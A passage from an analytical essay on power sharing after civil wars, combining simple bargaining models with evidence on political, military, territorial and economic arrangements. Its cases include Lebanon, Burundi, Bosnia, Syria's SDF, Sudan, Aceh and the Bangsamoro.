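Wucherpfennig models both possibilities. A government either excludes a group or offers it a share $x$ of power, and the group then decides whether to fight. Write $p$ for its chance of winning, $c$ for its cost of fighting and $\Omega$, between 0 and 1, for the credibility of the offer. The group accepts if

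$$\Omega x \ge p - c$$

If the group would win a war half the time, fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1, and the government offers 60 percent of power, then the offer's credibility, $\Omega$, has to be at least two-thirds. The objection that a president can remove his partner at will amounts to saying that $\Omega$ is close to zero.

A government in this model excludes weak groups because they wouldn't fight even if excluded. It also excludes groups so strong that they would fight even from inside the government. It has a reason to share power only with the groups in between, which would rebel if excluded but not if included.

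Wucherpfennig then estimates a statistical model of the same choices, using 29,734 yearly observations of ethnic groups between 1946 and 2017, which include 221 outbreaks of conflict. Power sharing reduced the risk of conflict. An ordinary analysis that ignored the government's choice understated this benefit by almost 20 percent, which supports the view that governments tend to share power in harder cases.

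The result depends on rough measures. Population share stands in for both a group's military strength and the amount of power it would receive, and general limits on the executive stand in for credibility. Non-violent coups count as peaceful power sharing. If a government expels a partner one year and the partner rebels the next, the data may record a war with an excluded group. That war would count as evidence for power sharing, even though it began because the partner's seat was easy to take away.

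These findings are compatible with Bormann and colleagues' results, because a particular group may be less likely to fight when it has a place in government, even if adding more groups gives the existing partners more rivals to fight. Neither study shows that a disarmed group can keep its place.

### When the coalition ends with an election

Many peace agreements guarantee seats only until the first election. Johnson argues that this gives rebels a reason to return to war before they disarm, which she calls pre-emptive defection. The government usually has the advantage in an election because it controls state money and institutions and never fully demobilizes. As the vote approaches, rebels can see that they are likely to lose both their seats and their means of fighting.

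Suppose that in the two-period example, a coalition gives the rebels 0.8 of the prize in the first period, and they then have a one in five chance of winning an election for the whole prize. They expect $0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$, which is less than the 1.1 they would get from war. If the loser of the election keeps a share $g$, the rebels expect $1.0 + 0.6g$, so guaranteeing the loser one-sixth of the prize is enough to make peace acceptable to them.

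In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a 2003 agreement created one president and four vice presidents from rival groups. The arrangement ended with the 2006 elections, in which the RCD, a former rebel movement, won less than 5 percent of the vote. The RCD's leaders had expected to lose and backed a new rebellion to keep their influence in the east.

Johnson tested the argument on 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. She counted a conflict as ended if the pair stopped fighting within six months and stayed at peace for at least five years. Seventy-two pairs met that standard.

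| Political terms in the settlement | Predicted chance that the conflict ends |
|---|---|
| No power sharing | 58% |
| A transitional coalition | 22% |
| Constitutional guarantees that outlast elections | 94% |

The gap is very large, but only about 22 of Johnson's 124 settlements had constitutional guarantees, and at least one of the successes among those 22 probably owes little to the guarantees. Angola's 2002 agreement followed the death of the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi and the near-collapse of his army, so his movement had little choice but to settle. In Burundi, a transitional agreement in 2000 counts as a failure and a constitutional agreement in 2003–04 as a success. The later terms may have been better, but the parties had also had three more years to tire of the war. Johnson found no clear set of earlier conditions that predicted which settlements would share power, although her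 data cannot capture everything the negotiators knew.

Permanent guarantees also need someone to uphold them. In 2018 Burundi adopted a new constitution that lowered the threshold for ordinary laws from two-thirds to an absolute majority, so the Tutsis can no longer block them with their 40 percent of the seats. South Sudan's government extended the transition in 2024 for another two years and then dismissed Machar before any election. Johnson's theory explains why rebels might leave a temporary coalition early, but in South Sudan the president removed his partner.

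### Fixed shares and changing strength

Even if both parties keep their word, a pact may stop satisfying them when their relative strength changes. Suppose two groups divide a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. A group that would win with probability $p$ could expect $p - 0.1$ from fighting, so an equal split satisfies both groups only while $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. If one group's chance of winning rises to 0.7, it can expect 0.6 from war, so it has a reason to fight unless its share increases.

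Lebanon's parliament had six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones from the 1940s until the civil war. The ratio reflected a 1932 census that found a small Christian majority. Higher Muslim birth rates and Christian emigration reversed the balance, but Christian leaders resisted a new count, and the state has not held an official census since. In the example's terms, a group with five-elevenths of the power prefers war once its chance of winning exceeds about 55 percent. The 1975 war also had other causes, including Palestinian armed groups and foreign intervention.

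Lebanon's Taif Agreement of 1989 divided parliamentary seats equally between Christians and Muslims and moved much of the president's authority to the cabinet. Christians were probably already a minority by then, so the new ratio protected a group that expected to keep shrinking. Lebanon has not returned to a general civil war since 1990, but Syrian troops stayed until 2005 and the Shia movement Hezbollah kept its weapons, so the division of seats was not the only restraint on the parties. Major cabinet decisions require the approval of two-thirds of the ministers, and the government falls if it loses more than a third of them, as happened in January 2011 when 11 of 30 resigned.

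From 1958 to 1974, under a pact with a fixed end date, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives divided seats in Congress and the cabinet evenly and alternated the presidency every four years. Neither party had to win an election to stay in government, and each knew when it would next hold the presidency. The two parties did not return to war with each other, but the pact shut out everyone else. Two guerrilla movements, the FARC and the ELN, formed in 1964. A third, the M-19, took its name from the date of the 1970 presidential election, which its founders believed the government had stolen.

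South Africa used a shorter guarantee. Its 1993 interim constitution entitled any party with at least 5 percent of the seats in the National Assembly to a proportional share of cabinet posts until 1999. The National Party, which had ruled under apartheid, joined Nelson Mandela's government in 1994 and left in 1996. The party no longer had a guaranteed say in government, but the permanent constitution of 1996 protected property and let the courts strike down laws. White South Africans also kept much of the country's wealth and many of its skilled jobs.

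| Arrangement | Fixed terms | Provision for ending them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1943 | Six Christian seats for every five Muslim seats | No date | Civil war from 1975 to 1990 |
| Lebanon, 1989 | Equal seats for Christians and Muslims | A stated goal of ending sectarian shares, with no date | No general civil war, but frequent deadlock |
| Colombia, 1958 | Equal posts for two parties and an alternating presidency | Alternation ended in 1974 | Peace between the two parties, rebellion by others |
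| South Africa, 1993 | Cabinet posts for parties with 5 percent of the seats | Expired in 1999 | No return to civil war |

A share is a poor guarantee for the declining side if the growing side can renegotiate whenever it gets stronger. The declining side then gets roughly what it could win by fighting at each point, which is all it had without an agreement. If nobody can renegotiate the shares, the declining side is safer at first, but the growing side becomes more and more willing to break the whole deal.

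Linking the shares to population would let them change without a new negotiation, but then the groups would fight over the census, as Lebanon's experience suggests. An expiry date avoids that dispute, but it works only if the protected group will have some other protection by then. Otherwise the group has the same reason to refuse to sign as the rebels in the example, who can foresee the second period. South Africa's white minority had such protection when its seats expired.

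### Limits on everyone instead of shares for each group

The protections that outlasted South Africa's guaranteed seats are what Graham and colleagues call constraining arrangements, which limit what any government can do. Examples include independent courts, religious freedom and bans on serving soldiers in parliament. Inclusive arrangements give named groups a part in joint decisions through reserved seats, grand coalitions and vetoes, while dispersive arrangements give authority to regional governments.

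Graham and colleagues used data on 19 institutions in 180 countries to estimate which arrangements helped democracies survive the next five years. An average democracy's chance of survival rose from 93.3 percent to 96.6 percent with a one-standard-deviation increase in constraints, which roughly halved the risk of breakdown. Inclusive arrangements had no significant effect across democracies as a whole.

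After civil wars the results were different. A one-standard-deviation increase in constraints raised democracy's chance of survival by 12.5 percent, and the same increase in inclusive arrangements raised it by 14.5 percent. Dispersive arrangements lowered it by 39 percent. These estimates are based on only 22 periods of democracy, so their exact sizes are unreliable. Inclusive arrangements helped prevent leaders from overthrowing their own democracies, but did not help prevent military coups or renewed civil war. Constraints were associated with fewer breakdowns of every type.

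These findings are about democracy, and a country can lose its democracy without going back to war. The constraints also include bans on ethnic parties, which may prevent a majority party from stirring up hatred but can also silence a minority. Still, the results give some support to critics who think peace agreements rely too much on fixed shares.

The best-known version of that criticism is Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild's *Sustainable Peace* (2005). They accept that offering seats may persuade fighters to sign, but think it makes a lasting peace less likely. Leaders who hold office as representatives of an ethnic group have a reason to keep ethnic divisions alive and to outbid moderate rivals. Office also gives them resources for the next dispute, and the veto lets them demand more by threatening deadlock. Wucherpfennig adds another objection from this literature, that rewarding rebels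 with office may encourage other groups to take up arms.

Roeder and Rothchild prefer power dividing, which would leave some decisions to private citizens and divide the rest among separate bodies with different majorities. A person might be in the minority on schools but in the majority on trade, so no single group would control everything and losing one vote would matter less.

Bosnia illustrates the complaint that fixed shares freeze wartime divisions. Its constitution, written as part of the 1995 peace agreement, reserves the three-person presidency and the upper house of parliament for Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that excluding them was unlawful discrimination. The judges accepted that the rules had been designed to end a brutal war, and did not require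 Bosnia to abandon power sharing altogether. But by 2025 Bosnia had not changed its constitution to comply, because the leaders who benefited from the reserved posts had to approve any reform.

Hoddie replied in his 2014 review that no state leaving a civil war had adopted power dividing. This suggests that frightened parties won't agree to it, though it doesn't show that it would fail. A group about to disarm wants to know who will stop the government from ignoring the courts, since courts have no army to enforce their rulings. The group's own ministers may not be able to stop the government either, as Machar found, but the group at least trusts them. South Africa's parties avoided having to choose at the start by relying on guaranteed cabinet seats while they wrote the constitution that would replace those seats.

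## Merged armies and separate armies

Former rebels without soldiers depend on others to enforce the seats, vetoes and court rulings that a settlement gives them. Military power sharing addresses this dependence more directly, but researchers usually use the term for two very different arrangements. In the more common one, the state takes rebel fighters, or at least their commanders, into a single national army. In the other, which Hoddie notes appears in a small number of settlements, each side keeps its own army.

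In a merged army, former rebels may hear about a planned operation, argue against it and perhaps refuse to take part, but their former enemy controls the chain of command that gives them orders and pays them. A separate army gives them no say over the government's forces, but it leaves them a force to fall back on if the pact fails.

### How much strength the rebels have to keep

In the two-period example, the rebels expect 1.1 from fighting at once, and disarming would cut their later chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.1. Suppose they can negotiate over how much strength they keep. Write $x$ for their share of the prize in the first period and $p$ for their chance of winning a war in the second. That war would be worth $p - 0.1$ to them, so the government will offer them exactly that much. They prefer peace, or are at least indifferent, if

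$$x + (p - 0.1) \ge 1.1$$

which means that $p$ has to be at least $1.2 - x$. Rebels who receive 0.6 in the first period must stay as strong as they were before the treaty. If they receive 0.8, a later chance of 0.4 is enough, and if they receive the whole prize, 0.2 is enough. (Rebels who could hold out for better terms in the second period would need 0.2 less in each case.)

Early payment can therefore replace much of the strength the rebels would otherwise have to keep, but not all of it, because rebels whose chance had dropped to 0.1 would still rather fight.

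At these minimum levels, every version of the deal gives the rebels 1.1 and the government 0.9. But the government risks being cheated if it hands over the whole prize early. If the rebels then refuse to disarm, they can demand another 0.5 in the second period, which would leave the government with 0.5, less than the 0.7 it expected from fighting at the start. The government will therefore want the rebels to disarm as it hands over the prize. If the deal lets the rebels keep their army, they can't cheat by refusing to disarm.

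The strength rebels keep in a merged army depends on whether they would act together. A crude model sets a side's chance of winning equal to its share of the soldiers who fight. If former rebels fill a fifth of the posts and would all leave with their weapons, their chance of winning is 0.2, just enough for rebels who received the whole prize early. If half would leave and half would fight for the government, the chance is 0.1, no better than if they had disarmed.

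| Arrangement | What the weaker side can do if the government breaks the deal |
|---|---|
| Individual recruits, scattered through the army | Pass on warnings and refuse orders one by one |
| Former rebel units under the army's command | Refuse orders together, or leave together with their weapons |
| A fixed share of all soldiers and officers | Make the army unreliable for an attack on their own group |
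| A separate army | Fight under their own commanders |

### Does military power sharing cause peace?

Hoddie and Hartzell found that peace was more likely to last when the parties fully carried out an agreement's military terms, which they attribute to costly signaling. The parties fully carried out these terms in eight of 16 cases.

But carrying out the terms may also protect the former rebels directly, whatever it reveals about the government. If signaling explains the finding, scattering the rebels through the army should reassure them as long as it is painful for the government, but if protection explains it, keeping them together in armed units should work much better. Hoddie and Hartzell's sample includes agreements to share military power and agreements to divide it, so we can't tell from the overall result which explanation is right.

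The sample is also very small. Suppose peace had lasted after seven of the eight fully implemented agreements and four of the other eight. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in seven.

A more serious problem is that peace may cause integration. Commanders who expect the peace to last have little reason to keep their best soldiers out of the merged army, while those who expect a war will send it the old and the sick.

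Rebels may also join a merged army for reasons unrelated to security. Hartzell and Mehler (2019), in *Power Sharing and Power Relations After Civil War*, contrast the view of integration as a credible commitment with Glassmyer and Sambanis's argument that rebels agree to it because of the economic opportunities in demobilization programs. If that is right, civilian jobs might do as much for peace as places in the army. A rebel general who becomes a deputy minister may be satisfied with a merger that leaves his captains unemployed. Hartzell and Mehler add that researchers have paid little attention to mid-level commanders, who could spoil the process, or to how ordinary fighters react when the promised places don't appear.

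### Toft's case for reforming the security forces

The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft argues in *Peace through Security* that negotiated settlements offer former enemies plenty of benefits but too little threat of harm if they break the terms. She proposes reforming the army and police so that the new state can punish whoever goes back to war.

She bases this on civil wars fought between 1940 and 2000. Of the 117 that had ended, 81 ended in military victory, 24 in a negotiated settlement and 12 in a cease-fire or stalemate. She finds that war was much more likely to resume after settlements than after victories, and that rebel victories were especially stable. A victorious army can hurt anyone who rebels again, and she argues that victorious rebels also tend to offer the losers something.

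In Hartzell and Hoddie's 2007 figures, by contrast, fighting resumed more often after victories. The two datasets cover different wars. Hartzell and Hoddie count 38 settlements up to 1998, while Toft counts 24 up to 2000, partly because she requires an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year. She also includes ten colonial wars, such as Algeria's war of independence. A defeated colonial power can go home, which makes a rebel victory look stable, but two groups who have to share a country don't have that option. I would want to see her comparison without those ten wars before relying on it.

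Her remedy also depends on whom the reformed army would be willing to punish. In the two-period example, the government breaks the deal. A better trained army that obeys the president would lower the rebels' later chance of winning and make them less willing to sign. The army's threat of punishment protects both sides only if the army would also refuse to help the president break the terms, which is more likely if officers from both sides command it.

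### Burundi's half-and-half army

Burundi is an example of how a share in the army can help a minority. Tutsis had dominated the army for decades, and Tutsi soldiers killed the country's first elected Hutu president in 1993. After the war that followed, Hutus feared another coup, and Tutsis feared what an elected Hutu government would do with its own army.

The Arusha agreement of 2000 addressed both fears by capping each ethnic group at half of the armed forces for a period the Senate would decide. A 2003 deal gave the largest Hutu rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, 40 percent of the officer posts. After the CNDD-FDD won the 2005 election, the former rebels controlled the government while Tutsis still filled about half the army. Under the crude assumption above, Tutsis would have had an even chance in a war if all their soldiers had acted together, and neither group could safely order the army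 to attack the other.

This balance partly survived its first big test in May 2015, when a general tried to overthrow President Pierre Nkurunziza, who was seeking a disputed third term. The general was a Hutu and a former CNDD-FDD commander, and the army did not simply split between Hutu and Tutsi. The coup failed within two days, and the country did not return to full-scale civil war. But over the next few years, many officers from the old Tutsi-led army were killed, arrested or driven into exile.

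An ethnic quota does not prevent a purge like this, because the government can replace a Tutsi officer it distrusts with one it trusts and still meet the quota. South Sudan's president similarly kept the opposition's vice presidency filled but chose who held it.

### Bosnia's separate armies and their merger

Bosnia began with separate armies. The 1995 Dayton agreement let the Bosnian Serbs keep their own army, while Bosniaks and Croats had a joint army that remained largely divided in practice. The agreement also limited heavy weapons and created a buffer zone between the Serb and Bosniak-Croat forces, and about 60,000 NATO-led troops arrived to enforce its military terms.

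The Serbs didn't have to trust a government in Sarajevo with their safety, which probably made the agreement easier to sign. We can't tell how stable the two armies would have been without the foreign troops, because no offensive could have gone ahead unless those troops let it through. Two armies facing each other also recreate the danger of a surprise attack, which is a good reason to add a buffer zone and outside monitors.

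Ten years later, the parties agreed to merge the armies. International officials pressed them hard, and closer ties with NATO depended on defense reform. A single professional force of about 10,000 soldiers replaced the old armies from January 2006. Its brigades are ethnically mixed, but most of their infantry battalions each draw their soldiers from a single ethnic group.

Bosnia's armies merged after ten years of peace, so the merger can't have caused that peace, which probably made the merger possible. Bosnia suggests that separate armies can eventually become a joint one, at least if outsiders are willing to stand between them for that long. The merger may be reversible. In 2021 the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik threatened to pull Serb soldiers out and form a Serb army again. He did not do so, but battalions drawn from a single group would make such a withdrawal easier.

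### What a kept army costs

If the weaker side keeps its own army after a peace agreement, it can defend itself if the other side breaks the agreement, but it can also break the agreement itself. The Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi went back to war after failing to win a majority in the 1992 presidential election. According to Hoddie and Hartzell (2010), in *Strengthening Peace in Post–Civil War States*, his wish to keep his army was an important reason for the collapse of Angola's next peace agreement, signed in 1994. They point out that rebel leaders may owe their wealth and influence to their armed forces, so an outside promise of safety may not persuade them to disband them.

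When a rebel leader delays disarming, the government has a hard time telling whether he is afraid or ambitious, because he would keep his best units in either case. Savimbi, for example, had reasons to fear disarming. If the government treats every delay as bad faith, it will attack rebels who only wanted protection. If it is patient, it may give a leader like Savimbi time to prepare for war.

Rebels who kept an army can also fight for a bigger share if they later grow stronger, for example by finding a new patron. A shift in the balance of power may leave disarmed rebels with an unfair share, but they are less able to start a war over it.

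A settlement that gives military posts to groups with fighters can also harm people outside the deal, because it gives other groups a reason to recruit fighters. Sudan's 2005 peace agreement let the southern rebels keep their army, and the south became independent six years later. But *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes* (Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, 2018) reports that the agreement recognized only two of more than 24 armed groups. Some of the others then increased their violence to win a place in the national army.

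### The Syrian Democratic Forces

Syria has moved from separate armies towards a merged one in under two years, mostly by force. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led movement that had been the main American partner against the Islamic State, controlled the northeast when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. *Syrian Democratic Forces*, part of a 2026 report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), puts the SDF's strength at around 100,000 fighters in early and mid-2025.

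On March 10, 2025, the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, and Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to integrate the SDF into the state by the end of the year, but they did not settle how. The SDF wanted to join as a bloc and keep its internal structure. *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), a timeline for Syria's state news agency, reports that Damascus rejected any independent military entity.

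The SDF had some reason to complain about unequal treatment. EUAA's *Syrian transitional government security forces* explains that other armed groups had entered the new army largely intact, with their own commanders. Sharaa had only limited control over several of them, including some implicated in mass killings on the coast in March 2025. Even if he meant to protect the Kurds, he may not have been able to make those units do so.

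The parties missed the deadline. Fighting began in Aleppo on January 6, 2026, and by January 18 the SDF had lost about 80 percent of the territory it had held at the start of the month. Arab tribal fighters, some of them defectors from the SDF, played a large part in the collapse. The United States, which had moved towards backing the new government, did not intervene.

The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) kept their army but still lost most of what they could fall back on if a deal failed, because their strength had depended on American support and on Arab fighters who turned out not to be committed to them. A party's strength on paper is a poor measure of what it could enforce, and a party whose outside support is fading can lose bargaining power by holding out for better terms.

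In the cease-fire of January 18, the SDF accepted that its fighters would join the state's forces as individuals. A second deal at the end of the month let some of them stay together in four brigades, three in a new division in the northeast and one for the Kobani area. The government announced in early May that the brigades had joined the army. According to ETANA Syria's *Brief* (2026), the central government was paying their fighters directly by June. On August 25 Abdi dissolved the SDF as an independent force, and two days later Sharaa made him a presidential adviser.

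Carrying out the rest has been slower. Kurdistan24's *EU Foreign Policy Chief Warns SDF-Damascus Ceasefire in Syria Remains Fragile* (2026) gives a planned strength of 16,000 for the first three brigades. By October, only about 6,000 former SDF fighters had joined all four brigades, according to Kurdpress' *Turkey calls for accelerating the process of integrating the Syrian Democratic Forces* (2026). That is roughly a tenth of the SDF's estimated 50,000 to 80,000 fighters in late January. In an interview published in November, Al-Monitor's *Syrian Kurdish leader Kobane* (2026), Abdi said the government had agreed to take all the SDF's fighters.

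The women's units have had more trouble, because the government does not want women in the army. Their spokesperson said in November that the Interior Ministry would take 800 fighters in two battalions. She had received no answer about nearly 1,500 others, and the government had not confirmed even the 800, according to VOA's *All-female Kurdish force in Syria to join Interior Ministry*.

Meanwhile the former SDF has been losing the means to fight on its own. It began handing over heavy weapons in September. Shafaq News' *Syrian army moves away former SDF tanks* describes the army taking five tanks, an artillery gun and two truckloads of ammunition out of the northeast. In the example's terms, the Kurds' later chance of winning has been falling since the January defeat, but in steps too small to give them a clear reason to go back to war.

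If this peace lasts, researchers may count Syria as a success for military power sharing. The brigades may help keep the peace, since they leave armed Kurdish soldiers near Kurdish towns. But both sides had already learned from the offensive who would win a war, and that alone could keep the peace for years.

The two sides still disagree about who should command these soldiers. Turkey, which regards the SDF as an extension of its own Kurdish insurgents, is pressing for "one country, one army" and wants Damascus to take real control of the brigades, not just integrate them in name. The more control Damascus has over the brigades, the less they can protect the Kurds from it.

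## Regional autonomy and shares of revenue

Territorial power sharing lets the weaker side govern its own region, so that side depends less on having friendly soldiers in the national army. Its officials run the schools, hire the local police and collect some of the taxes, and a hostile president would have to send people in to stop them. The weaker side also gains offices, a payroll and a place to organize, and it is reassured, and the government worried, because these would make another rebellion easier to mount.

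Autonomy gives a particular region its own legislature and executive, with exclusive authority over certain policy areas, while the national government keeps control of the army and foreign policy. Under partition, the region becomes a separate state with its own border and army. Ordinary decentralization gives local governments across the country tasks such as running clinics, and the national parliament can usually take them back with an ordinary law.

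### Does autonomy keep the peace?

Yılmaz (2007), in *Breaking the Cycle of "Civil" Violence*, followed 144 cases since 1945 in which a civil war ended or the parties signed a political settlement. By the end of 2004, 77 had failed. Countries with a federal system or an autonomous region at first had about 39 percent of the risk of failure that centralized countries had, and the gap narrowed slowly. Each additional veto point, meaning a party or legislative chamber whose agreement the government needs, raised the risk by 16 percent.

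Yılmaz argues that a side may concede vetoes when the war is going badly, then want to revise the deal once the fighting stops. The vetoes then block every legal way to do so. Cyprus in 1963, where the president tried to remove the Turkish Cypriots' vetoes, fits this explanation well.

The evidence for a contrast between autonomy and vetoes is weaker than these figures suggest. The estimate for vetoes is significant only at the 10 percent level, and many of the veto points are ordinary coalition partners, not minorities with a right to block laws. Yılmaz also counts coups, state massacres and clashes that kill as few as 25 people a year as failures. When only new civil wars count as failures, the hazard ratios are 0.65 for decentralization and 1.12 for each veto point, and neither is statistically significant.

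*Consociational Democracy and Postconflict Peace* (Binningsbø, 2005), a study of 118 postconflict societies between 1985 and 2002, also found that territorial autonomy was associated with lasting peace. Grand coalitions rarely had a significant effect. Binningsbø could not test vetoes because she found no data on them.

Results also depend on how autonomy is measured. In *Territorial arrangements and ethnic conflict management*, Neudorfer, Theuerkauf and Wolff (2025) ran otherwise identical analyses of ethnic civil war using indicators from ten datasets. They found a significant reduction in risk with some indicators but not others. The indicators cover different powers, from a region's right to borrow money to its seats in an upper house. A former rebel group would care about the difference, because seats in an upper house don't give it money of its own.

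Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, conclude that partition is more likely than autonomy to preserve peace after wars between rival national movements. But governments rarely agree to partition, and the few that do may be the ones least willing to fight again. A new border can also leave other enemies on the same side, as in South Sudan, where civil war began two years after independence from Sudan.

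### Secession or reabsorption

David Lake and Donald Rothchild think autonomy tends not to last. In Hoddie's summary of their argument, autonomous regions eventually either demand their own state or lose their powers to the national government. According to student notes on their chapter, Wikisum's *Lake and Rothchild*, disputes over which government may do what usually go to a national court tied to a government the majority controls. The court's rulings gradually move power back to the capital, until the region either submits or resists violently.

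Fearon's model of gradual concessions suggests that the region would usually submit to a series of small losses like these. A sudden loss, such as the removal of its soldiers, is more dangerous.

Lake and Rothchild set no deadline for their prediction, so they could say that any surviving autonomy arrangement has not failed yet. The Åland Islands have governed themselves within Finland since the early 1920s, though the islanders never fought a civil war over autonomy.

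### Sudan from 1972 to 1983

Sudan's first experiment with regional autonomy lasted eleven years. The Addis Ababa Agreement of 1972 ended a war that had begun in 1955. Southern rebels signed it after Haile Selassie, Walter's example of a personal guarantor, promised to protect them. The agreement joined three southern provinces into one region with an elected assembly and its own executive in Juba. The region could levy taxes, and the government in Khartoum also promised it grants. Half the troops in a southern command of 12,000 were to come from the South, many of them former rebels.

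The agreement was also hard to change legally. An amendment needed the approval of three-quarters of the national parliament and then two-thirds of southern voters in a referendum.

The funding arrangement failed first. The South had few businesses to tax, so it relied on Khartoum for most of its budget, and Khartoum regularly paid much less development money than it had promised. The region then lost control over its own leaders when President Jaafar Nimeiri dissolved the southern assembly in 1980 and again in 1981, and put a general in charge the second time.

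By then Nimeiri had more to gain from breaking the agreement. He had made peace in 1977 with northern parties that disliked the agreement, and the American company Chevron had found oil near Bentiu, in the South. In 1980 his government tried to redraw the regional boundary so that the oil would lie in the North, but backed down after southern protests.

The former rebels' place in the army was the last protection to fail. In early 1983 the government in Khartoum ordered southern units to move north, away from the region they might have defended. Soldiers at Bor refused, and the army attacked them in May. Many of the soldiers fled to Ethiopia and helped form a new rebel movement, the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA). On June 5 Nimeiri divided the South into three weaker regions by decree, without the referendum the law required.

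The government in Khartoum could withhold money without a confrontation, but it couldn't move the southern soldiers without fighting them. The South put up with a decade of missing money and the dissolution of two assemblies, but war returned once the government tried to remove the southern troops. The amendment rule, which looked like the strongest protection on paper, didn't delay the decree at all. Nimeiri also had some southern support, because politicians from Equatoria, one of the three provinces, resented the influence of the Dinka, the South's largest ethnic group, and wanted the region divided.

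### Aceh after 2005

In Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, the rebels gave up much more of their armed strength than the southern Sudanese had, yet the peace has lasted longer. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had fought Indonesia for independence since 1976. It dropped its demand for independence in an agreement signed in Helsinki in August 2005, eight months after a tsunami devastated the province. By the end of the year, GAM had surrendered 840 weapons and Indonesia had withdrawn the soldiers and police it had brought in from elsewhere. Monitors from the European Union and five Southeast Asian countries stayed until December 2006.

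The agreement let the Acehnese form local political parties, which Indonesian law did not allow elsewhere, and promised Aceh 70 percent of the revenue from its oil and gas. A former rebel won the governorship in 2006, and GAM's party became the largest in the provincial parliament in 2009. The movement's former military commander, Muzakir Manaf, has been governor since February 2025.

GAM had no army that could hold Jakarta to these terms. It may have disarmed anyway because it was already losing. In the two-period example, suppose the rebels' chance of winning at the start is only 0.2. Fighting on is then worth 0.3 to them. The government can offer that much in the first period alone, so the rebels will disarm even if they expect nothing later.

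That explains why GAM signed, but not why Jakarta left the province in GAM's hands for two decades. Indonesia had become a democracy, so a president who sent the army back would have had to answer to voters and parliament. Aceh's main gas field was also running out, which left little to seize. Jakarta instead set up a special fund for the province, due to end in 2027.

Jakarta has not carried out all of the peace agreement. It never created the human rights court it had promised, and it rejected Aceh's choice of GAM's flag as its provincial flag. In 2025 the interior ministry assigned four islands that Aceh claimed to a neighboring province, a dispute much like the one over Bentiu. President Prabowo Subianto returned them to Aceh within weeks.

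### The Bangsamoro in 2026

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) has kept more of its fighters than GAM did. Its 2014 agreement with the Philippine government led in 2019 to an autonomous region, the Bangsamoro, on Mindanao and nearby islands. The MILF's chairman, Murad Ebrahim, headed the interim government until March 2025, when President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. replaced him with Abdulraof Macacua, a former MILF commander.

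South Sudan's president had replaced Machar in much the same way, but an election followed in the Bangsamoro. Turnout on September 14, 2026 was 84 percent, and Daily Sabah's *Philippines' Muslim Bangsamoro declares historic election results* reports that Macacua's party won 31 of the 80 seats and Murad's won 24. On October 30 the new parliament elected Macacua chief minister by 51 votes to Murad's 27, according to Arab News' *In historic first, Philippines' autonomous Muslim-majority region elects chief minister*.

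Yeni Şafak's *Philippines, Moro Islamic Liberation Front reaffirm KL peace commitments after Bangsamoro elections* (2026) reports that the MILF's chief negotiator, Mohagher Iqbal, alleged vote-buying and pre-marked ballots. Even if the count was fair, Macacua had run the region for 18 months before the vote as Marcos's appointee.

The autonomy has also split the movement that won it. In June the MILF removed Macacua as its military chief. In Hartzell and Mehler's book, John Ishiyama examined 53 armed groups that became political parties and found that territorial power sharing in particular made them more likely to split. In the same book, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham studied movements seeking self-determination and expected territorial concessions to divide them at first but unite them over time, as satisfied factions dropped their claims.

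The MILF is using its remaining fighters as leverage to get money from the government. By July 2024, 26,145 of its 40,000 fighters had gone through decommissioning, the process of registering them and taking weapons out of use. The MILF put off the last phase in 2025, saying the government had not delivered the promised help. The government says it has spent about 4 billion pesos on support since 2019, on top of 100,000 pesos in cash for each fighter, according to *Completion of MILF decommissioning pushed to advance Bangsamoro peace, says SAP Lagdameo* (2026).

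These fighters may be a weaker fallback than you would expect from their number. Only 2,575 of the weapons covered by the process remained, fewer than one for every five remaining fighters, though many people in the region own unlisted guns.

The law gives the regional government a fixed share of national tax revenue, which Manila must release automatically, while aid to former fighters depends on separate programs and budgets. The main dispute over money is about this aid, which Manila can underfund without breaking the rule on automatic release.

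In 2024 the Philippine Supreme Court made the Bangsamoro smaller by ruling that the province of Sulu was not part of it. The ruling supports Lake and Rothchild's point about who settles disputes, but it isn't clear evidence of bias towards Manila, because Sulu's voters had rejected joining.

The final agreement that would formally complete the peace process was still unsigned on October 20 (Daily Tribune, *MILF peace deal awaits Marcos-Murad meeting*, 2026). Guay reported on November 6 that Marcos had since met MILF leaders (*Marcos meets MILF leaders to advance peace process in BARMM*, 2026). Marcos's term ends in June 2028, and his successor will not have personally made these promises.

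Nicaragua tried regional autonomy on a much smaller scale. A 1990 agreement gave the Contra rebels 23 self-governing zones where they were to disarm and settle as civilians. The zones had little revenue to govern with, and the national government was slow to provide land and services. Some of the former rebels took up arms again within about a year.

### Economic power sharing

Economic power sharing can give groups a share of oil or mineral revenue, redistribute income or land, or put group members in charge of public bodies such as a mining commission.

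Hartzell argues in her chapter of the same book that such terms could strengthen regions against the central government, narrow the gap between identity groups, or enrich individual leaders. She thinks the last is the most likely, because governments are reluctant to share wealth and often careless about carrying out the terms they accept, while world markets and international institutions limit what is left to share.

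A group whose leaders have become rich may be no safer than before. In Aceh, former rebel commanders went into construction and won public contracts. The contracts give these men a reason to keep the peace, but they don't protect the Acehnese if the Indonesian government later decides against autonomy.

### Who holds the money

A promise to pay former rebels every year has the same flaw as the original deal. Calling the payment a share of oil revenue doesn't change that if the government collects the oil money first.

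Things are different if the region collects the money itself. Suppose that in the second period of the example, the region's chance of winning a war is $p$, and a war would still cost each side 0.1. If the government holds the money, the region has to threaten war to get any of it, so as before it receives only $p - 0.1$. If the region holds the money, the government has to start the war. It will leave the region with a share $h$ as long as

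$$1 - h \ge (1 - p) - 0.1$$

which means that the region can keep up to $p + 0.1$.

| Region's chance of winning a war | Most the government will pay it | Most it can keep if it collects the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

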